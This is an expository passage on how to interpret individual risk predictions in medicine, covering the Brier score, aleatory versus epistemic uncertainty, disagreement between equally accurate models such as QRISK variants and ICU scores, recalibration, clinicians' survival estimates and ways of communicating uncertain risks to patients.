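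Finally, the 60% could be a physical chance, a property of the patient's body and circumstances, like a loaded die's tendency to land on one side. The estimate could then differ from the true value, but nobody could observe the error. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, finds little evidence that a person's risk would settle on one value as we learned more about them. Complete knowledge might change it to 0 or 1, just as knowing the position and movement of every molecule might let us predict a coin toss. In that case 60% would be wrong for every patient, as 50% was in Dwork and colleagues' thought experiment.

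Dawid suggests judging forecasts against outcomes instead of supposed true risks, in every group the forecaster could pick out using the information available. In the long run, forecasters who have the same information and pass all these checks must give essentially the same probabilities. These probabilities are the closest thing to correct individual risks, but they depend on the information, and usually nobody can compute them. A doctor who has seen a patient's scan could put the chance of survival at 75% while one who hasn't puts it at 60%, and both could be right in this sense.

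### Uncertainty that more data can't remove

Riley and colleagues describe how a doctor might explain a 30% risk of death within five years. Of 100 people with the same characteristics, about 30 would die in that time and 70 would survive, and the doctor doesn't know which group the patient will be in. That uncertainty would remain even if the 30% were exactly right.

The Brier score shows how large it is. Suppose a patient's chance of survival really is 60% and the forecast is 60%. The squared error is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the patient lives and (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 if the patient dies, so the expected score is

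0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24

This is the best expected score that any forecast for this patient can get, yet it is barely better than the 0.25 for saying 50% about everyone. In general, if the true probability is p and the forecast is q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term p(1 − p) comes from not knowing the outcome, which researchers call aleatory uncertainty, and (q − p)² comes from not knowing the probability, which they call epistemic uncertainty. More records of the same kind can reduce only the epistemic part. A forecast of 70% for this patient would have an expected score of 0.25, which is 0.01 worse than the perfect forecast. We would need roughly 370 such patients before we could expect to distinguish a difference that small from chance.

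The aleatory part can shrink if doctors learn to measure something new. Suppose a blood test divides patients with a 60% chance of survival into two equal groups, one with a 90% chance and the other with a 30% chance. The best expected score then falls from 0.24 to 0.15, the average of 0.09 in the first group and 0.21 in the second. Data from ten times as many patients, without the blood test, would leave the best expected score at 0.24.

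Confusing uncertainty about a probability with uncertainty about the outcome leads to meaningless intervals. Dawid criticises a 2007 paper on predicting violence for its card-game illustration. A player loses if the dealer turns up a diamond and wins otherwise, so the chance of winning is 75%. The paper gave a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 99% for a single deal. But the chance needs no interval, because anyone who knows the deck knows that it is exactly 75% and is unsure only whether the next card is a diamond.

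### Equally accurate models that disagree

Stern uses six patients to explain how two models can be equally accurate and still disagree about a person. Three of the six will die. A model divides them into a high-risk group of three, two of whom die, and a low-risk group of three, one of whom dies. The high-risk group can contain any two of the three patients who die and any one of the three who survive, which gives nine possible models. All nine have the same calibration and discrimination. But each patient who dies is in the high-risk group in six of the models and in the low-risk group in the other three, so the patient's predicted risk is 67% or 33% depending on the model.

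Real models disagree in much the same way. Stern describes a 1995 study in which Lemeshow and colleagues applied two models of death in intensive care, APACHE II and MPM II, to 11,320 patients. The models had similar discrimination and calibration, and their average predictions differed by only 1 percentage point. But their predictions differed by 10 to 20 points for 19.1% of patients and by more than 20 points for another 19.8%. APACHE II has 12 risk factors and MPM has 13, but they share only three, so the models grouped patients differently.

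A patient's predicted risk also depends on the choice of model. *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models* (2020) compared 19 ways of predicting cardiovascular disease in 3.6 million patients in England. The models had similar C-indices of about 0.87, but for patients with a risk of about 10% according to QRISK3, a random forest predicted between 2.9% and 9.2% and a neural network between 2.4% and 7.2%. Both ranges lie below 10%, which suggests that at least one of the methods was biased, probably because some of the machine-learning models ignored censoring.

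Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019) used only Cox models in *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, so that explanation doesn't apply to their results. They started with the variables in QRISK2, an earlier version, then added others, including anxiety, alcohol abuse, region and calendar year. The C-index for women rose only from 0.86 to 0.87. Among women whose risk was 9% to 10% in the starting model, the middle 95% of risks in the fullest model ranged from 4.4% to 16.3%.

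The starting model's average confidence interval for these women was only 9.1% to 9.9%. It was narrow because the model was fitted to millions of records. But it measured only how precisely the model estimated the average risk for women with the same values on its own variables, not how much the risk would change if the model also took account of where a woman lived or when she was assessed.

Models can also disagree about which patients will die. In *Predictive divergence in machine learning models for clinical mortality risk*, Magalhães and Chiavegatto Filho (2026) trained five models on the same 22 measurements from patients with COVID-19 in five Brazilian hospitals. All five had an AUC of 0.85 or 0.86. They all classified the same 66.5% of test patients correctly and the same 11.5% incorrectly. For the other 22%, the prediction depended on the choice of model. The researchers had balanced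 the training data by duplicating records from the smaller outcome group, which usually distorts predicted probabilities and may have caused some of the disagreement.

An extreme difference between models' predictions for one patient needs checking, because it may come from a poor model. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* (Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues, 2026) reports a patient whose risk of a blood clot in the leg ranged from 3% to 37% across five methods. The 3% came from a random forest with a lower AUC and poor calibration. Logistic regression and a neural network, which both had an AUC of 0.84, gave 36% and 37%. For another patient, three models with an AUC of 0.84 gave 1.1%, 1.2% and 2.8%. This smaller difference is more telling because the usual threshold for further investigation is 2%, so the choice of model could change what a doctor does.

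*Multiclass risk models for ovarian malignancy* takes the view that a model's main purpose is to improve decisions for a population. By that standard, two models that lead to equally good results on average are equally good, even if they disagree about many individuals. This is reasonable for a health service choosing a policy, but less reassuring for a patient whose treatment depends on which model the hospital uses.

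### Using the disagreement to improve both models

When two models give many patients different survival probabilities, the patients' outcomes can show that at least one model is wrong. Suppose model A gives 300 patients an average survival probability of 70% and model B gives the same patients an average of 50%. Whatever share of the 300 survives, at least one model's average must be off by 10 percentage points or more. If 65% survive, B's average is 15 points too low, and raising each of B's predictions for these patients by 15 points reduces its Brier score.

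Roth and Tolbert explain how to repeat this step until the models nearly agree. Every correction lowers a Brier score by at least a certain amount, and a Brier score can't fall below zero, so the process must end. They estimate that bringing two fairly accurate models within 5 percentage points of each other for 95% of people would take up to about 34,000 people with known outcomes, ignoring constant factors in the formula. Most clinical survival datasets are far smaller.

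Roth and Tolbert acknowledge that the method doesn't solve the problem for one patient. The patient may be among the 5% for whom the models' estimates still disagree. Even if both models estimate 60%, a third model that uses a new blood test might justifiably estimate 30%.

### Other hospitals and later years

A model's probabilities also depend on where and when its developers collected the data. External validation tests the model on patients from another place or period. Three kinds of change can make the model fail this test.

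A Cox baseline reflects the average of everything the model doesn't record, so it will be wrong at a hospital whose patients are sicker in unrecorded ways. In the Brazilian study, the share of COVID-19 patients who died ranged from 6.9% at one hospital to 60.8% at another. Patients at the second were about eight years older on average, which explains part of the gap, but a model without the right information on how ill patients were couldn't be calibrated at both hospitals. Even models trained separately at each hospital had AUCs ranging from 0.67 to 0.90.

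A patient's calculated risk can also depend on which measurements are available. If a patient's cholesterol is missing, the QRISK calculator substitutes the average for people of the same age, sex and ethnicity. Pate and colleagues found the cholesterol ratio in fewer than 40% of records. The same formula could give the same patient different risks at a clinic that measures cholesterol and at one that relies on the substitute.

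Care and the general health of the population also change. Pate and colleagues found that the hazard of cardiovascular disease fell by about 4% per calendar year between 1998 and 2015. A decline like this barely affects the C-index, but ten years of it would reduce the hazard to about two thirds of its original level and a ten-year risk of 15% to about 10%, the threshold at which English guidelines recommend considering statins.

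When Pate and colleagues included the trend and their other additions, about 3.8 million people in England moved below a 10% risk, or 57% of those who had been above it in 2016. Statins may have caused part of the fall in disease, but the hazard fell even faster, by about 6% a year, among people already taking them. The researchers couldn't check the new predictions for 2016, because that requires ten more years of follow-up, and they recommend studying the trend further before relying on it.

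Riley and colleagues describe a model that failed in new patients when predicting whether breast cancer would return within five years. In the external validation, the interval for the actual risk was about 25% to 45% among women with a predicted risk of 20%, so the model underestimated their risk. Among women with a predicted risk of 80%, the interval was 78% to 100%, which is compatible with the prediction.

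A simple recalibration might repair this model. If the true risk in the first group was 35%, the middle of the interval, the hazard was about 1.9 times as high as predicted. Multiplying every woman's hazard by 1.9 would raise a predicted risk of 20% to 35% and one of 80% to 95%, which fits both groups. A hospital would have to check the correction at other levels of risk and in other women before using it. Riley and colleagues mention recalibration as a possible remedy but don't report a corrected version, so this calculation only illustrates how multiplying the hazard by one number could fix a model with the wrong baseline.

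A model's ranking of patients often carries over to new populations better than its calibration. *Pre-existing and machine learning-based models for cardiovascular risk prediction* tested existing risk scores on 222,998 Korean adults. An American score had a C-index of 0.738, close to the 0.751 of a neural network trained on Korean data. The neural network was better calibrated, with a Hosmer-Lemeshow total of 86 compared with 171, although the test rejected the calibration of both. The Swedish heart attack network showed the same pattern in an American hospital. The errors of GPT-5.6-Sol, a language model, also varied between cohorts.

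### How well doctors predict survival

Doctors can see things that a model's inputs leave out, such as how a patient walks into the room. Their predictions are the usual alternative to a model's. Researchers have compared doctors' predictions with what happened to thousands of patients, mostly people with advanced cancer.

The review *Prognosticating for Adult Patients With Advanced Incurable Cancer* includes a Japanese study of 2,036 patients in palliative care. A doctor's estimate counted as accurate if it was within a third of the actual survival time, so for a patient who lived six months it had to be between four and eight months. Doctors were accurate for 35% of patients, too optimistic for 45% and too pessimistic for the remaining 20%.

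Even a doctor who knew the risk perfectly might not do better than 35% accuracy. Suppose a group of patients all have the same constant hazard and the doctor knows exactly what it is. The best single estimate of survival time would be within a third of the truth for only about 25% of them, because survival times vary so much. Real patients differ in ways that doctors can see, which makes some deaths easier to predict, but much of the error in these studies probably comes from aleatory uncertainty rather than poor judgement.

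Doctors can underestimate survival more often than they overestimate it. In *Performance of clinician prediction of survival in oncology outpatients with advanced cancer*, eight oncologists estimated how many weeks 200 outpatients would live. They were accurate for 33.5% of patients, too pessimistic for 43.5% and too optimistic for 23%. The estimates they rated with higher confidence were not significantly more accurate.

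In 83% of cases, the oncologists correctly predicted whether the patient would live 12 weeks. The published figures imply that 37 of the 200 patients died within that time, so predicting survival for everyone would have been right in 81.5% of cases. But the oncologists identified 19 of the 37 patients who died, which made their predictions more useful than the small difference in accuracy suggests.

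Broad categories of survival are only somewhat easier to predict than exact times. *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival* covers 1,833 patients with advanced cancer, each assessed by a doctor and a nurse. Their agreed prediction of whether the patient would live for days, for weeks, or for months or longer was right 61.9% of the time. When doctors predicted death within a week, they were right 77% of the time, and nurses were right 79% of the time. But doctors had predicted only 37% of the deaths that did occur within a week, and nurses 35%, so most of these deaths came sooner than they expected.

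Another approach is to ask doctors whether they would be surprised if the patient died within the next year. Gupta, Burgess and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprise Question and clinician-predicted prognosis*, combined results from 56 groups totalling 68,829 patients. Doctors and other staff identified about 69% of the patients who died, but the results varied greatly between studies.

None of these results shows whether a doctor or a model would do better for the same patient. In an American study cited in the review, doctors' estimates for 222 patients with advanced cancer had a C-index of 0.58. This isn't comparable with the C-indexes of the models described earlier, most of which were higher, because ranking patients who are all close to death is harder than ranking people at every stage of a disease.

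### A range, a named group or no answer

A doctor can show the limits of an estimate by giving a range with it. Riley and colleagues use the breast cancer validation to work out what a patient with a predicted risk of 80% could be told: among 100 people with the same estimate, between about 78 and 100 will have a recurrence within five years. The same range can lead patients to different decisions. If a man's risk of prostate cancer is 0.5% with an interval from 0.1% to 10%, an 85-year-old with other serious illnesses might decide against a biopsy, while a healthy 40-year-old might want more tests because his risk could be as high as 10%.

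The evidence on whether ranges help patients is mixed and mostly indirect. Patient groups consulted by Riley and colleagues generally wanted to know how uncertain their own predictions were. An international group that sets standards for patient decision aids advises caution, because uncertainty can be distressing and hard to understand. A review found that reactions depend on the person and on how the doctor presents the information. A range can also give false reassurance. An interval of 9.1% to 9.9% looks precise, but adding variables to the model moved some women in Pate and colleagues' study to 5% and others to 16%.

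Naming the reference group takes little effort and makes clear what the number describes. *Predicting Adverse Health Outcomes in Long-Term Survivors of a Childhood Cancer* recommends saying that 11 of 100 people with the same risk factors will develop a disease, rather than that this patient has an 11% chance. A doctor could tell the 78-year-old, "Of 200 people over 75 treated here, 90 were alive five years later. People with small tumours did better, but we have seen very few people your age with one."

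When a percentage comes without a named group, people interpret it in their own ways. Dawid describes a survey in which researchers asked pedestrians in five cities what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow meant. Some thought that three out of ten forecasters expected rain, and others thought that the number described how much rain would fall. The standard meaning is that three out of ten days with weather like today's are followed by a day with rain. Dawid also cites the actress Angelina Jolie, who wrote in 2013 that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. The figure apparently came from a testing company's website, which gave it as the upper limit for people with a mutation in either of two genes. Evidence that people misread unlabelled percentages is a good reason to name the group, but it doesn't show that patients make better decisions when a doctor does so.

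The remaining option is to give no estimate. Because their intensive-care models disagreed, Lemeshow and colleagues concluded that doctors shouldn't use them to decide an individual's care, though they still considered the models suitable for discussing prognosis and comparing hospitals. A more selective rule would be to withhold the estimate only when a patient's range is too wide to guide the decision. Riley and colleagues describe a model that predicts the need for urgent care after starting chemotherapy. Its developers suggested gathering more information whenever the interval included the 20% threshold for action.

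In the chemotherapy study, predictions were more uncertain for Black patients than for other groups. If doctors withheld every estimate with a wide interval, Black patients would probably go without an estimate more often. The remedy would be to collect more data on them.
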